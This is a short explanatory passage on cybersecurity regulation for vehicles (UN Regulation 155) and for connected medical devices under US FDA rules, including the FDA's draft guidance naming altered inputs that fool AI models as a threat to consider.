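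UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. It requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and to assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them, test the protections and monitor for attacks after sale. Manufacturers largely choose the tests themselves, and the regulation doesn't require one with altered road signs.

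Since 29 March 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to address cybersecurity. When they apply for approval, they must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities, a list of software components and evidence of processes to keep the device secure. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling and security testing. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists altered inputs that fool a model among the threats to consider. Guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law.

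A model that only schedules maintenance for a truck fleet or a factory will usually fall outside all three sets of rules.
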